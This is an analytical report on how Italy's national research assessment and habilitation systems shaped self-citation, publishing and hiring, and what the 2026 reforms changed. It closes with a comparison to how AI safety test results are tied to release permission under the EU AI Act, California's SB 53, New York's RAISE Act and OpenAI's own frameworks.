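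Someone would have to read the papers to tell necessary self-citations from padding. Peroni and colleagues hoped to classify self-citations by whether a reader needs the cited work to understand the new one. Their own colleagues told them informally that most self-citations are necessary, but this is weak evidence because people who pad their reference lists have little reason to admit it. A reviewer is also unlikely to object to one extra reference in every six papers, although Abramo and colleagues expect journal editors and reviewers to notice excessive self-citation.

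The chemist's motive matters more for judging whether anyone behaved badly than for judging whether the indicators are reliable, because citation counts rise without better research either way. Padding that raises the median hurts candidates who don't pad, but if everyone adds the same number of self-citations, nobody gains or loses.

Self-citation increased after 2012 at every rank and in every discipline that Abramo and colleagues examined, but for most professors the increase was modest. Nobody has established how much of it was gaming and how much was honest credit for earlier work.

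## What happened to publishing, collaboration and choice of topics

Researchers can easily raise a score by adding self-citations, but they can also publish more of the work that counts, put similar work into a form that counts for more, or stop doing work that counts for nothing. Italian researchers clearly published more after the reforms, and in some fields they moved toward the kinds of publication that the rules rewarded. The evidence that they abandoned topics is much weaker.

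### More papers, in Italy and elsewhere

The roughly 7,000 engineering researchers at Italy's public universities about doubled their output of Scopus-indexed documents within ten years. *Examining “Salami slicing” publications as a side-effect of research performance evaluation* (D'Angelo, 2024) followed more than 25,000 science professors and found that their output also rose significantly after the ASN began.

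Much of this growth would probably have happened without the evaluations. *Do performance-based research funding systems affect research production and impact?* (Checchi, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2019) compared the Scopus publications of 31 countries from 1996 to 2016. It estimated that engineering publications grew by about 7% a year in the average country, apart from any effect of funding reforms. At that rate output doubles in ten years, as it did among the Italian engineers. Part of the worldwide growth came from Scopus adding journals. However, Italian universities were losing staff while the number of researchers rose in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, so output per researcher may have grown faster in Italy than the comparison suggests.

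The main aim of the 31-country study was to find out whether countries publish more once they link university funding to research performance. Eighteen countries introduced such a link during the period, and the other 13 served as a comparison group. In simplified form, the model is

log(*P*) = *c* + *a* × *Reform* + *b* × *Reform* × *t* + *trend*

*P* is a country's publications in a given year, and *c* covers lasting differences between countries. *Reform* is 0 before performance funding and 1 afterward, and *t* counts the years. The immediate jump is *a*, and *b* captures how it grows or fades. The researchers ran the model once with a straight-line trend for all countries and once with a separate worldwide level for each year. The second version copes better with uneven changes such as additions to Scopus. These are the estimated jumps, with a simpler model for the last row:

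| | Straight-line trend | Separate level for each year |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | +19% | +13.5% (not significant) |
| Citations per paper, relative to the world average | +3.6 points (not significant) | +4.7 points (weakly significant) |
| Share of papers in the top 10% of journals | +0.4 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

Checchi and colleagues conclude that the extra output fades after a few years. Their straight-line estimate implies a slower decline, since a 19% gain that shrinks by 1.2 points a year takes about 16 years to disappear. But their other estimate is consistent with no gain at all. Citations improved only slightly, and the measure includes self-citations, which matters for Italy. All three researchers had posts at ANVUR, which makes their failure to find an effect on publication in top journals more credible.

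The averages are also weak evidence about Italy in particular. The study dates Italy's reform to 2011, one year before the ASN, and it cannot separate the effect of assessing research from the effect of paying for results. Italian and Spanish papers were both cited less than those of other large industrial countries at the start of the period, and both countries had passed the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by the end. Spain did this without performance-based university funding, so the VQR isn't needed to explain Italy's progress. But a country without such funding may still reward individual researchers, as Romania did in the comparison group.

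*How to Pay for Scientific Research*, a later study by Checchi, De Fraja and colleagues, covered the same number of countries over the same years. It found modest gains in the quantity and prestige of publications, but none in influence, its measure of long-term scientific impact. Those gains might still be worth having, depending on the cost. The first VQR cost about €71 million, according to *Only good intentions?*, a thesis chapter on Italian sociologists. By comparison, the ministry's competitive programme for research projects had about €90 million to give out in 2015.

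### A miracle or an illusion?

Baccini, Petrovich and De Nicolao (2019) call Italy's sharp rise in citation impact a mirage that came from self-citation and citation clubs. In *The Italian miracle is an illusion*, they point out that Italy overtook the United States on this measure in 2012, despite cuts to research money and staff.

Between 2008 and 2016, Italy's inwardness rose by 4.7 percentage points more than the average of the ten other rich countries. If all of those extra citations were padding, removing them would lower Italy's total by roughly 6%, which could change whether Italy ranks above the United States when the two are close. But in the 31-country study, citations per paper rose by about 1.8 points a year relative to the world average even without a funding reform, or 14 points over eight years. Padding on the scale that Baccini and colleagues measured is too small to explain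 a rise that large, and Italy was catching up with other countries. Most of the "miracle" therefore looks like a trend that Italy shared with others, plus some inflation.

### Getting inactive professors to publish

The first VQR gave universities a strong reason to pay attention to professors who published nothing. It deducted half a point for each missing work, so getting an inactive professor to produce one poor paper gained a university as many points as improving another professor's paper from "acceptable" to "excellent". Universities could not avoid the deduction by moving inactive professors to teaching-only jobs, because Italy requires all professors to do research.

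The weakest universities appear to have responded to performance funding. After it began, the research productivity of Italian universities converged, mainly because the lowest performers improved so much, and universities in the south gained the most. This comparison uses publication data rather than VQR grades, so changes in the VQR's rules cannot have produced the result. But some of the lowest performers in any period are having an unusually bad spell and would tend to recover without a reform.

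A newly active professor may not be doing new research, because a productive colleague can add the professor's name to a paper, a practice known as gift authorship. *When research assessment exercises leave room for opportunistic behavior*, which tracks 31,381 professors from 2004 to 2016, treats gift authorship as a possible way for universities to limit the penalty for inactive staff. It would raise the count of active professors just as new research would.

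In *Italy's National Research Assessment*, Prota (2019) doubts that selective funding is effective in a country where research performance varies so much between regions and within universities. Funding depends on a university's average performance, so a university that loses money because of its inactive professors may have to cut the budgets of its best ones.

### From conference papers to journal articles

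Italian engineers also published a growing share of their work in journals rather than at conferences. The ASN gave them a reason to, since it counted their journal articles but not their conference papers. The rule may have improved their work, if journals reviewed it more thoroughly, or it may only have delayed publication. Engineers in other countries may have made the same shift for other reasons, so without a comparison we can't tell how much of it the ASN caused.

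Researchers can also publish more by splitting one study into several papers, which is called salami slicing. D'Angelo looked for it indirectly, by measuring how much the reference lists of a professor's papers overlapped. If a chemist divides one battery experiment into three articles, all three will probably cite much the same literature. The reference lists overlapped more after the ASN began, but D'Angelo found no evidence linking this to salami slicing.

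D'Angelo takes the results as support for the view that quantitative assessment has had very positive effects and that the feared side effects do not appear in the data, but the results do not support so strong a conclusion. Overlapping references can show that papers deal with similar subjects but, as D'Angelo acknowledges, not that they came from one divided study, so the method could miss a good deal of slicing. The decline in originality might itself be a side effect, since professors who stay close to their previous papers can publish faster. The study covers only Italians, so it cannot show whether reference lists also became more repetitive elsewhere.

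### Class A journals

In fields such as history and law, the ASN counted articles in class A journals instead of citations, so scholars gained from publishing in those journals whether or not anyone read their articles.

*Journal ratings as predictors of articles quality* reports that the VQR told reviewers in these fields to judge an article on its merit, regardless of its journal or language. Reviewers could still see where an article had appeared and may have been swayed by a famous journal. But only the ASN counted class A articles automatically, so a rush toward those journals would point more to the ASN's link to permission than to the VQR's link to funding.

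Sociology is the best-studied case, and the results conflict. *The impact of a national research assessment on the publications of sociologists* (Akbaritabar, Bravo and Squazzoni, 2021) examined Italian sociologists' publications indexed in Scopus from 2006 to 2015. It found that they published more in journals that were influential for the assessment, some of them of doubtful quality. *Only good intentions?*, an earlier version of the same research covering the same years, found that they published less in the journals on ANVUR's list.

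The earlier version shows how fragile such a result can be. Its data include 1,029 sociologists, of whom only 58% had any publication in Scopus, and 409 of their 2,607 papers appeared in journals on the list. Scopus covered about half of the 50 Italian journals that ANVUR had ranked. A different way of deciding which journals counted could easily reverse the trend. The analysis also has no comparison group, so even a clear change might have had other causes. The later finding is plausible but too uncertain to rely on heavily.

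The journal list may have steered sociologists towards Italian journals by making them a safe option. Experts in each field helped classify the journals in which they and their colleagues published, and they ranked most Italian journals with a national readership as highly as prestigious international ones. The Italian journals were usually easier to get into, so a sociologist who wanted credit quickly had little reason to try the international ones. In organisation studies, the number of class A articles grew considerably after the reforms, but citations did not keep pace.

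Journals adapted too. Italy's sociological association, AIS (2020), reported that its own journal had a bilingual website that met ANVUR's requirements for class A, more articles in English and new foreign members on its scientific committee, and had taken the first steps toward inclusion in citation databases. Some of these changes help readers abroad, so the class A list may have improved journals as well as redirecting authors. However, meeting formal requirements does not make the articles better. The association was also dissatisfied with how ANVUR ran the list, and published an open letter demanding more transparency about updates (Research Professional News, *Anvur’s compilation of publications, which determines Italian professorships, must be more transparent*).

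### Working with researchers abroad

The first VQR rewarded international work directly, giving internationalisation a 10% weight in a set of indicators where the quality of the submitted works counted for half. Italian researchers collaborated more with colleagues abroad in the following years, but so did researchers elsewhere.

In *The impact of Italian performance-based research funding systems*, Abramo and D'Angelo (2023) projected earlier trends in international co-authorship forward and compared the projections with what happened in Italy and in the rest of the world. They conclude that the increase in Italy may be a response to the VQR or part of a worldwide move toward collaboration on increasingly complex problems. This agrees with Baccini and colleagues' finding that the share of Italian papers with foreign co-authors did not rise unusually fast. More international publication was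 a gain for Italian research, but comparison with other countries gives little reason to credit the evaluations for it.

The figures for sociologists again conflict. Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, reported that their international collaboration had grown by more than half in ten years, probably because of ANVUR. But *Only good intentions?* found that their average share of foreign co-authors fell after the assessment. The magazine's figures cover a larger group of 1,227 sociologists, including postdoctoral researchers, who may have been more international than their seniors.

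### Did the ASN select better professors?

A system that promotes better researchers could improve universities even if nobody changed how they worked. The evidence that this happened is weak. Recently hired and promoted staff had higher VQR scores, but this adds little support. In *Only good intentions?*, sociologists promoted between 2010 and 2016 were not significantly more productive than the others in the sample. That comparison does not identify unsuccessful applicants, so it cannot show whether the committees chose well among the candidates.

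In *Diversity of backgrounds and ideas*, Zacchia, Corsi and D'Ippoliti studied two entire cohorts of Italian economists and found signs of gender bias. They also found that economists who worked in less popular fields or used heterodox (non-mainstream) methods were less likely to qualify for the top positions, regardless of their bibliometric indicators.

D'Ippoliti's *Research Evaluation in Economic Theory and Policy Making* gives figures for 540 candidates for associate professor. A candidate whose share of heterodox publications was ten percentage points higher was 6.5 points less likely to qualify, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 13 points. There is firmer evidence that candidates who worked on a wider range of subjects did worse.

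Connections with committee members initially appeared to raise a candidate's likelihood of success by 6 percentage points. Adjusting for topics and methods reduced the estimate to 3 points, which could be due to chance. D'Ippoliti interprets this to mean that the effect of connections disappeared, though a smaller advantage could remain. The result suggests that committees partly favored people who did research similar to their own, and that people who did similar research were also more likely to know one another.

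Heterodox economists did worse than other candidates with similar indicators, so the thresholds cannot explain the gap. The most likely cause is the committees' judgment. Replacing metrics with expert review would therefore not have protected unusual research in economics, and might have made its position worse. Committees may have had the same preferences before 2012, so the study does not show that the ASN created the bias. But the ASN did make such preferences harder to escape, because candidates the national committee rejected could not turn to a sympathetic department.

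### Work that the rules ignored

Young economists who see that unusual topics reduce their chances of qualifying may avoid them. Zacchia and colleagues describe growing pressure on candidates to conform to a standard research profile. But they studied who qualified, and selection can change the mix of topics in universities even if no economist switches fields.

Scientists have a similar reason to be cautious about changing fields. A chemist who moves from batteries to medical sensors may need several years to publish in the new field, and those years still count toward the period the ASN assesses. In *Do research assessment systems have the potential to hinder scientists from diversifying*, Abramo and Di Costa (2024) consider such caution a possible side effect of many evaluation schemes. They think it matters because major global problems require research across disciplines.

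Scienza in rete's *The epistemic consequences of bibliometrics-based evaluation* reports interviews with 12 experienced scientists in fields from physics to philosophy. Most described a drastic change in researchers' attitudes after metrics arrived. They described changes that publication counts would miss, but 12 people are too few to show how common these changes were, and people often blame a system they dislike for things that would have happened without it.

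Abandoned work is especially hard to find because most studies rely on databases that never covered the types of publication involved well. If a sociologist gives up a book about a local factory to write an article in English, Scopus records the new article but not the abandoned book. These studies could be missing a lot, since journal articles made up only 26% of the works that scholars in the humanities and social sciences submitted to the first VQR. Most of the rest were books and book chapters.

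Effects on teaching are even harder to trace, because a publication database would show extra papers but not any loss of teaching time. The ASN thresholds gave no credit for teaching, and standard economic models of incentives predict that people will neglect an unrewarded task if it competes for time with a rewarded one. Italian professors may therefore have spent less time with students after 2012.

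## How Italy changed its rules, and what the changes solved

Since 2012 Italy has revised both systems, and the latest revisions rely less on fixed numbers and more on people reading research. The 2020–2024 VQR dropped its scoring algorithm, and Parliament abolished the ASN. The evidence of gaming is thin for the VQR's link to funding but much better for the ASN's link to permission.

### Several indicators instead of one

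A common remedy for gaming is to use several indicators, so that raising one is not enough. Italy did this from the start by requiring science candidates in the ASN to pass two of three thresholds. The rule evidently did not prevent self-citation from increasing, since Baccini and colleagues and others measured increases while it was in force. The indicators overlapped too much, because a well-placed self-citation raises both a scholar's total citations and h-index, and passing those two thresholds was enough.

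The first VQR combined its indicators in a way that was harder to exploit. It compared an article's citations with its journal's impact factor, which a researcher can hardly change by citing their own article. If the citations looked much better than the journal, the article usually went to reviewers, so padding the citations did not secure a top grade. Using several indicators helps most when inflating one leaves the others unchanged and somebody investigates the mismatch. This requires extra reviewing and delays papers with unpadded citations whose indicators happen to disagree.

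### Reviewers instead of an algorithm

The fourth VQR went further and had reviewers grade every article. Celletti, who coordinated the round for ANVUR, explains that citation indicators could inform the reviewers but could not replace their assessment or automatically put a work in a merit class. Panels also saw the number of self-citations beside the total, so they could distinguish an article with 40 citations, 25 of them by its own author, from one with 40 citations by other researchers.

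ANVUR did not tell reviewers how much to discount self-citations. A fixed deduction would have treated everyone alike but punished researchers who had good reason to cite their earlier work. Leaving the discount to reviewers avoids that problem, though two reviewers may treat the same number of self-citations differently. Counting self-citations also misses groups of researchers who cite one another to raise their totals.

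The change required a lot of work. ANVUR appointed 723 panel experts, up from 450 in the first VQR, and 6,740 outside reviewers helped them. The outside reviewers wrote only about 11 reviews each, so the panels did most of the work. Chiara Oldani, an economist, argues in *The State of Italian Universities. Anvur Report* that the results would have been the same if each researcher had submitted only their best work. That would have cut the reading by 60%. The typical random error in the average score would rise from about 0.006 to 0.009 for a university that now submits 2,500 works, which is still small, and from 0.06 to about 0.09 for a department that submits 25. Oldani's proposal would therefore harm the funding formula little but the ranking of departments more, and evaluators would learn even less about what researchers produce beyond their best paper.

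It is too early to know whether the new rules changed how researchers cite. The ministry issued the decree for the round in August 2023, when researchers had already written most of the papers it covered. Showing self-citations to VQR panels also does not change the promotion thresholds, which are the more likely cause of the increase after 2012.

Large differences in severity between panels are one drawback already visible. Celletti's conclusions include a plan to analyse how reviewers in the sciences and the humanities work, partly to limit such differences.

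The new approach partly follows the Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment, a European agreement that ANVUR was among the first to sign. Its signatories commit to basing evaluation on peer review, supported by responsible use of metrics. In *How to appropriately combine quantitative and qualitative methods in research assessments* (2025), Sarlo and Malgarini, who both work at ANVUR, similarly describe the VQR's history as a gradual move from semi-automatic scoring to using metrics and AI tools to support experts.

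The agreement also calls for signatories to abandon inappropriate uses of journal indicators, especially the impact factor, and to avoid institutional rankings. ANVUR still gave its panels the impact factor and several other journal metrics. The word "inappropriate" allows this, but a busy reviewer may well judge a paper by its journal. ANVUR also still ranks departments. In this round, it followed the agreement most clearly in its treatment of peer review.

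### Why the government abolished the ASN

The government gave the Senate its reasons in *Revisione delle modalità di accesso, valutazione e reclutamento del personale ricercatore* (Senato della Repubblica, 2025). The ASN was supposed to certify a minimum standard, but scholars who passed came to see it as giving them a right to a post. They pressed for it to stay valid longer, and Parliament extended it in steps from four years to twelve. A chemist could then qualify on recent papers, publish nothing for a decade and still apply for a professorship. Self-citation was not among the government's main reasons.

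The government also objected that two sets of committees assessed the same publications, first nationally and then at the hiring university, and that pass rates varied widely between fields. It said that most committees in fields with citation indicators treated reaching the thresholds as sufficient. But in the first round, committees rejected nearly half of the applications that met the requirement, so either they became more lenient later or the government overstated the problem. If they became more lenient, the thresholds mattered more over time and applicants had more to gain from padding.

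Senato della Repubblica's *Nota di lettura, A.S. 1518* (2025) gives some of the costs of the system that replaced the annual rounds. The system received 38,377 applications between May 2021 and June 2023 and another 18,533 by March 2025. Running the online platform cost about €1.7 million over four years, or roughly €30 per application. The time of the professors on the committees was probably the larger expense, since they could ask for a reduced teaching load.

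The government also complained of an enormous volume of litigation, counting 2,271 appeals. However, the 2012 round and the two latest ones alone drew about 116,000 applications, so at most about one in 50 led to an appeal. Abolishing the ASN may move some of these disputes to the local competitions.

### What replaced it

Law 129/2026 keeps a national minimum but removes the national judgment. The table compares the two systems for professorships filled by open competition.

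| | Under the ASN | Under Law 129/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum record | National thresholds for each field and rank, compared with each candidate's own indicators | Requirements that candidates declare they meet and the hiring committee checks |
| National committee | Five members for each field | None |
| Hiring committee | Chosen under each university's own rules | One member chosen by the university and four outsiders drawn by lot |
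| Publications | Up to a maximum that depended on the field and rank, for the national committee | 10 to 15, for the hiring committee |
| Candidate's appearance | Depended on the university | Discussion of the publications and a trial lesson |

The ministry sets the requirements for each field and rank by decree, after a proposal from ANVUR. By law, they must take account of teaching, research in Italy and abroad, and competitively funded projects, and must include minimum indicators for how much a candidate has published and how steadily. The law does not mention citations. If the decree leaves them out, the direct reward for self-citation at this stage will disappear, though candidates will have a stronger reason to publish something every year. If the decree brings citation thresholds back, candidates will have much the same incentive to cite themselves as before. Marco Antoniotti's remark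 in *Concorsi universitari* (2026) that the law abolishes the ASN "but only a little" may therefore prove correct.

The change will be slow. The old rules stay in force until the ministry issues its decrees, which were already late in early November 2026. Scholars who hold the ASN will count as meeting the new requirements until it expires, so someone who qualified under the old thresholds in 2025 could use that qualification until 2037.

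The law also requires ANVUR to evaluate new professors three years after they start work, and the results will affect their university's share of the ordinary fund. The government expects universities to choose professors more carefully if bad choices reduce their funding. Italy is thus replacing part of a permission link on scholars with a funding link on their employers.

That funding link may be too weak to deter favouritism. On the earlier estimate, a better VQR grade for one article brings a university about €3,000 a year. A professor whose three papers were excellent rather than standard would bring in about €9,000 more a year, plus a smaller amount from the recruitment money. A department that wants to hire its own candidate might easily accept that loss, especially because the university bears it. A university on the 2026 funding floor would have lost no money that year from slightly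 lower scores. The new evaluation could have a larger effect, but the law leaves its details to ministerial guidelines. Few professors are likely to start under the new rules before 2027, so the first evaluations should come around 2030.

### Will local favourites return?

The government says the law will reduce nepotism, but many academics expect the opposite. According to Il Post's *È stata approvata la riforma dei concorsi universitari proposta dal governo* (2026), the critics include 144 scientific societies, which fear that universities will gain power and design competitions for a chosen candidate. The Società Italiana di Economia, the Italian economists' society, argues in *ANVUR, università e ricerca* that the ASN curbed local interests, made young researchers less dependent on powerful professors, and encouraged them to publish more internationally.

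This fear has some support from Durante and colleagues, who found that surname concentration rose in some areas after universities took over hiring in 1998. The new law restores part of that system by removing the check that came before a university's decision, but it also takes away much of the university's control over who decides. Until now, each university set the number of outsiders on its hiring committees. Four of the five members will now be outsiders drawn by lot from a national list, and in most fields nobody can serve if they sat on a similar committee in the previous year. The economists' society had asked for a national list while the bill was before Parliament.

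Universities still have other ways to help a favoured candidate. They can limit the post to a specific topic within the field, and a narrow enough topic may fit only one person. A university can have good reasons to hire a specialist, so an outsider cannot easily tell a real need from a tailored advertisement. The committee names the most deserving candidate, but the department still formally proposes the appointment.

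The draw also gives less protection in small fields. If fewer than 40 professors are available, the committee has three members and only two are drawn. Suppose the university's own member and one in eight of the outside professors would back the department's favourite. The favourite would then have a majority about 8% of the time on a five-member committee in a field with 160 outside professors, and about 24% of the time on a three-member committee in a field with 32. The real difference could be larger, because professors in small fields are more likely to know one another.

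Losing the national committee may help some scholars, because under the new law a heterodox economist whom one committee rejects can try again elsewhere with a different one. But most economists are mainstream, so the draw will mostly select mainstream economists, and the change may help less than giving the choice to a sympathetic department would.

On 30 July 2026 the ministry signed a two-year agreement with ANAC, the national anti-corruption authority, to address some of these risks. ANAC will help draft the principles for the decrees on candidates' requirements, committee members and the draw, according to il Giornale's *Università, MUR-ANAC firmano protocollo per trasparenza nei concorsi e reclutamento* (2026). It will also help design anti-corruption measures for universities to adopt. ANAC's president, Giuseppe Busìa, named tailored advertisements as one of the targets. The agreement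 could improve the draw and the rules on conflicts of interest, but its value depends on decrees that the ministry had yet to issue. It is too early to compare hiring before and after the reform.

### Who controls the evaluator?

ANVUR will propose the new requirements and later judge the people universities hire under them. The government changed how it appoints the agency's leaders in the same year that it changed the recruitment law. Under a presidential decree of January 2026, the minister proposes ANVUR's president, whom the agency's board used to choose, and the president of the republic makes the formal appointment.

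The minister must propose a president from a shortlist of three drawn up by a five-member selection committee. The European Research Council and the Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy, select two of the committee's members. The relevant parliamentary committees also give an opinion. The president serves for four years and cannot be reappointed, which removes one reason to please the minister.

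Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto del Presidente della Repubblica recante modifiche al regolamento* (2025) contains the government's case for the change. The government wanted a simpler and cheaper structure, and its draft cut the board from seven members to four and the advisory committee from 17 to nine. The government also promised to define the agency's independence more fully, while respecting the ministry's political direction. The phrase "political direction" does not distinguish between a minister setting broad priorities, such as more attention to teaching, and a minister pressing for a convenient result.

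The Società Italiana di Economia warned that ANVUR could become an instrument of the ministry, and complained that the government had for months delayed appointing members whom experts had already selected. The *Decision on the Substantive Change Report* (2026), by the Register Committee of the more neutral body that keeps the European register of quality-assurance agencies, welcomed the stronger role for ANVUR's advisory board but noted that the new way of choosing the president affected the agency's independence. The body will examine the consequences when ANVUR next applies to renew its registration, which runs until May 2029.

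ANVUR was never fully independent of the minister. *Valutazione scientifica e valutazione di stato* (Caso, 2024) quotes the economist Fiorella Kostoris, who objected in 2008 that the minister chose all seven board members directly or indirectly. Under the previous rules, the minister picked them from a list of 10 to 15 names, and so could turn down three to eight people when filling the whole board. The ministry now asks for a separate shortlist of three candidates for each seat (MUR, *Notice for the identification of four shortlists of three candidates*, 2026), so the minister turns down two out of every three and has more influence over the board than before.

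The new board took office in July 2026 under Venerando Marano, according to Italpress' *ANVUR, insediato il nuovo Consiglio Direttivo guidato da Venerando Marano* (2026). Its evaluations of new professors will be among the best evidence on whether the recruitment reform worked, and a minister may want a favourable answer, though there is no evidence that the board has altered a result to suit the ministry. Publishing the data behind those evaluations would let outsiders check them. ANVUR already publishes a list of the works assessed in the VQR, but outsiders would also need the grades to check its conclusions.

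### Fixed rules and judgement

Fixed numbers limit favouritism because a committee cannot change how many citations a protégé has, but candidates who know what is counted can work to increase it. Expert judgement is harder for candidates to manipulate, since a padded list of references does little to impress someone who reads the paper carefully. However, it leaves more room for favouritism, because an outsider can rarely prove that a committee's praise was a favour.

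Michele Ciavarella has supported both bibliometric evaluation and expert review. In 2019, he and D'Antuono argued that bibliometric evaluation had helped to increase the impact of Italian research. In *Reclutamento universitario* (November 2026), he and Cacucciolo criticised the distorting effects of numerical thresholds and called for independent experts to read a few works by each candidate. They gave the example of John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry after publishing relatively little.

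The emphasis has changed, but this is less of a reversal than it first appears, because the 2019 paper was mainly about the effect of evaluation on a whole country and the 2026 article is about choosing individual professors. Metrics could encourage a country to do more research and still be a poor way to choose between two chemists. Ciavarella also still supports incentives. The 2026 article describes the new law as a step in the right direction but still too bibliometric and bureaucratic, and it proposes guaranteeing recruitment a minimum weight in the premium funding. It also calls for ANVUR to evaluate how universities choose professors, as well as what the winners publish.

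Jumper is an example of whom a threshold can exclude, but one case is little evidence of how often that happens. Candidates with few papers surely include many more ordinary scholars than future laureates. The argument for reading candidates' papers is stronger if committees can tell the two apart, and the modest agreement between VQR reviewers suggests that committee members will often disagree. But a hiring committee has more evidence than a VQR reviewer, since it reads ten or more papers and questions the candidate.

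In 2017, three leading science academies, the French Académie des Sciences, Germany's Leopoldina and Britain's Royal Society, insisted that evaluations rest on expert assessment "under all circumstances". Their statement, quoted in ROARS's *La bibliometria di stato è nociva*, was a response to the gaming of citation counts. Busìa, whose job is to prevent corruption, wants clear measures of research results and publications so that committees judge candidates on ability and not on how close they are to them. Each recommendation is a sensible response to the problem it addresses, but following it makes the other problem worse.

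Peer review can also be gamed. Baccini (2024) calculates that Italy's rate of retractions per publication for fake peer review, in which someone rigs the reviews a journal relies on, is 2.7 times the world average. This figure covers journals, not hiring committees, and does not by itself show that the ASN was responsible. But when a promotion system relies on journals to have checked the work, rigged reviews can also help someone get promoted.

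Using both methods leaves the weaknesses of each in place. From 2016, ASN candidates had to reach the thresholds and then convince a committee. An excellent scholar with few citations failed at the first stage, and a heterodox economist with good indicators could fail at the second. Candidates still had a reason to pad their records, and committees could still show favouritism among those who reached the thresholds. Requiring candidates to pass both stages mainly protects against unqualified ones, but it also rejects more good ones.

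The draw in the new law partly avoids the trade-off. It makes favouritism harder, because a department cannot be sure who will judge its favourite, and it does not give candidates a number to inflate. However, it may select professors who know little about a candidate's specialty. Parliament limited that risk by requiring at least two members from the relevant discipline when the advertisement names one. The draw also depends on the quality of the list, and to get on the list professors must meet the same kind of numerical requirements as candidates for full professor.

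## How AI safety test results are tied to permission and money

AI developers so far face few rules like Italy's. The laws in force require them to test their models, manage the risks and publish an account of what they did, but none sets a score that a model must reach before release. The clearest pass-or-fail rules are those companies wrote for themselves, and hardly any money depends on safety scores.

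### Four kinds of rule

Suppose a government worries that a new model could help someone break into a power company's computers, and testers have 50 hacking tasks that show how good a model is at this. The government could use the test in four ways:

| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | What happens if the model completes 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | Publish the result | The public finds out |
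| Process duty | Run the test and follow a written plan for handling the risk | The plan may call for more safeguards |
| Permission link | Release only models that complete ten tasks or fewer | The developer may not release the model |
| Funding link | Nothing, but it earns a bonus that shrinks with each completed task | The developer receives less money |

The ASN tied evaluation results to permission, and the VQR's premium share ties them to funding. Italy's experience is much less informative about duties to disclose results or follow a process. Developers under those duties still have some reason to want good results, because customers, investors and journalists read them, but no rule sets the reward for a better result.

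Real rules often combine several kinds of link. For example, a process duty becomes a permission link if the process includes a point where the developer must stop.

### What the laws require

Three laws deal specifically with the most capable models:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
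| Main kind of rule | Process duty | Disclosure duty | Disclosure duty |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. After a bad test result, the developer must reduce the risk, but the Act sets no failing score.

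The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how developers can comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply. Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. The developer therefore sets the threshold for permission and also decides whether it has passed, whereas Italian chemists did not choose the h-index they needed for a professorship.

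The Commission can disagree with the developer's judgement, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing. Of the powers in these three laws, this is the closest to tying government permission to test results, but it depends on officials' judgement of risk, not on a test score.

According to the website TensorFeed, SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also follow their framework, so if a company promises in it not to release a model until certain tests come out well, releasing the model without those results would break the law. The company may change this rule if it publishes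 the new version and its reasons for the change.

How much this matters depends on what companies put in the framework. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both SB 53 and the EU Act. When it announced the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The newer document applies the relevant parts of the older one. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may be harder for California to enforce.

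The New York legislature's original version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. California's legislature had passed a comparable ban in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, calls SB 53 far weaker than SB 1047.

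Legislators in both states voted to tie permission to deploy to safety test results, but neither ban became law. Even these bans would have worked more like the ASN's committees than its thresholds, because someone would have had to judge whether a risk was unreasonable.

The fines do not tie funding to test results either. They punish a developer for breaking a duty, so one that honestly reports an alarming result and manages the risk properly owes nothing. The fines also vary greatly in size. A single fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company with the heaviest duties, whereas the EU could fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

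### Rules that companies set for themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a pass-or-fail condition. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose dangerous abilities reach the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, top leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision.

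A developer can still release a model that reaches a threshold, but the release costs more. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by requiring stronger safeguards for the release. From 2016, an ASN candidate who missed the thresholds could not qualify by meeting extra requirements instead.

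A company can also change its thresholds more easily than Italy could. OpenAI overhauled its safety rules in August 2026, when its models were approaching the Critical level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered the original framework, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. That is a good reason to revise a rule, but outsiders will find it hard to tell such a revision from one that just removes an inconvenient limit.

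OpenAI has since moved toward safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough, already used in aviation and nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper describes full safety cases as an aspiration because making them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft is difficult.

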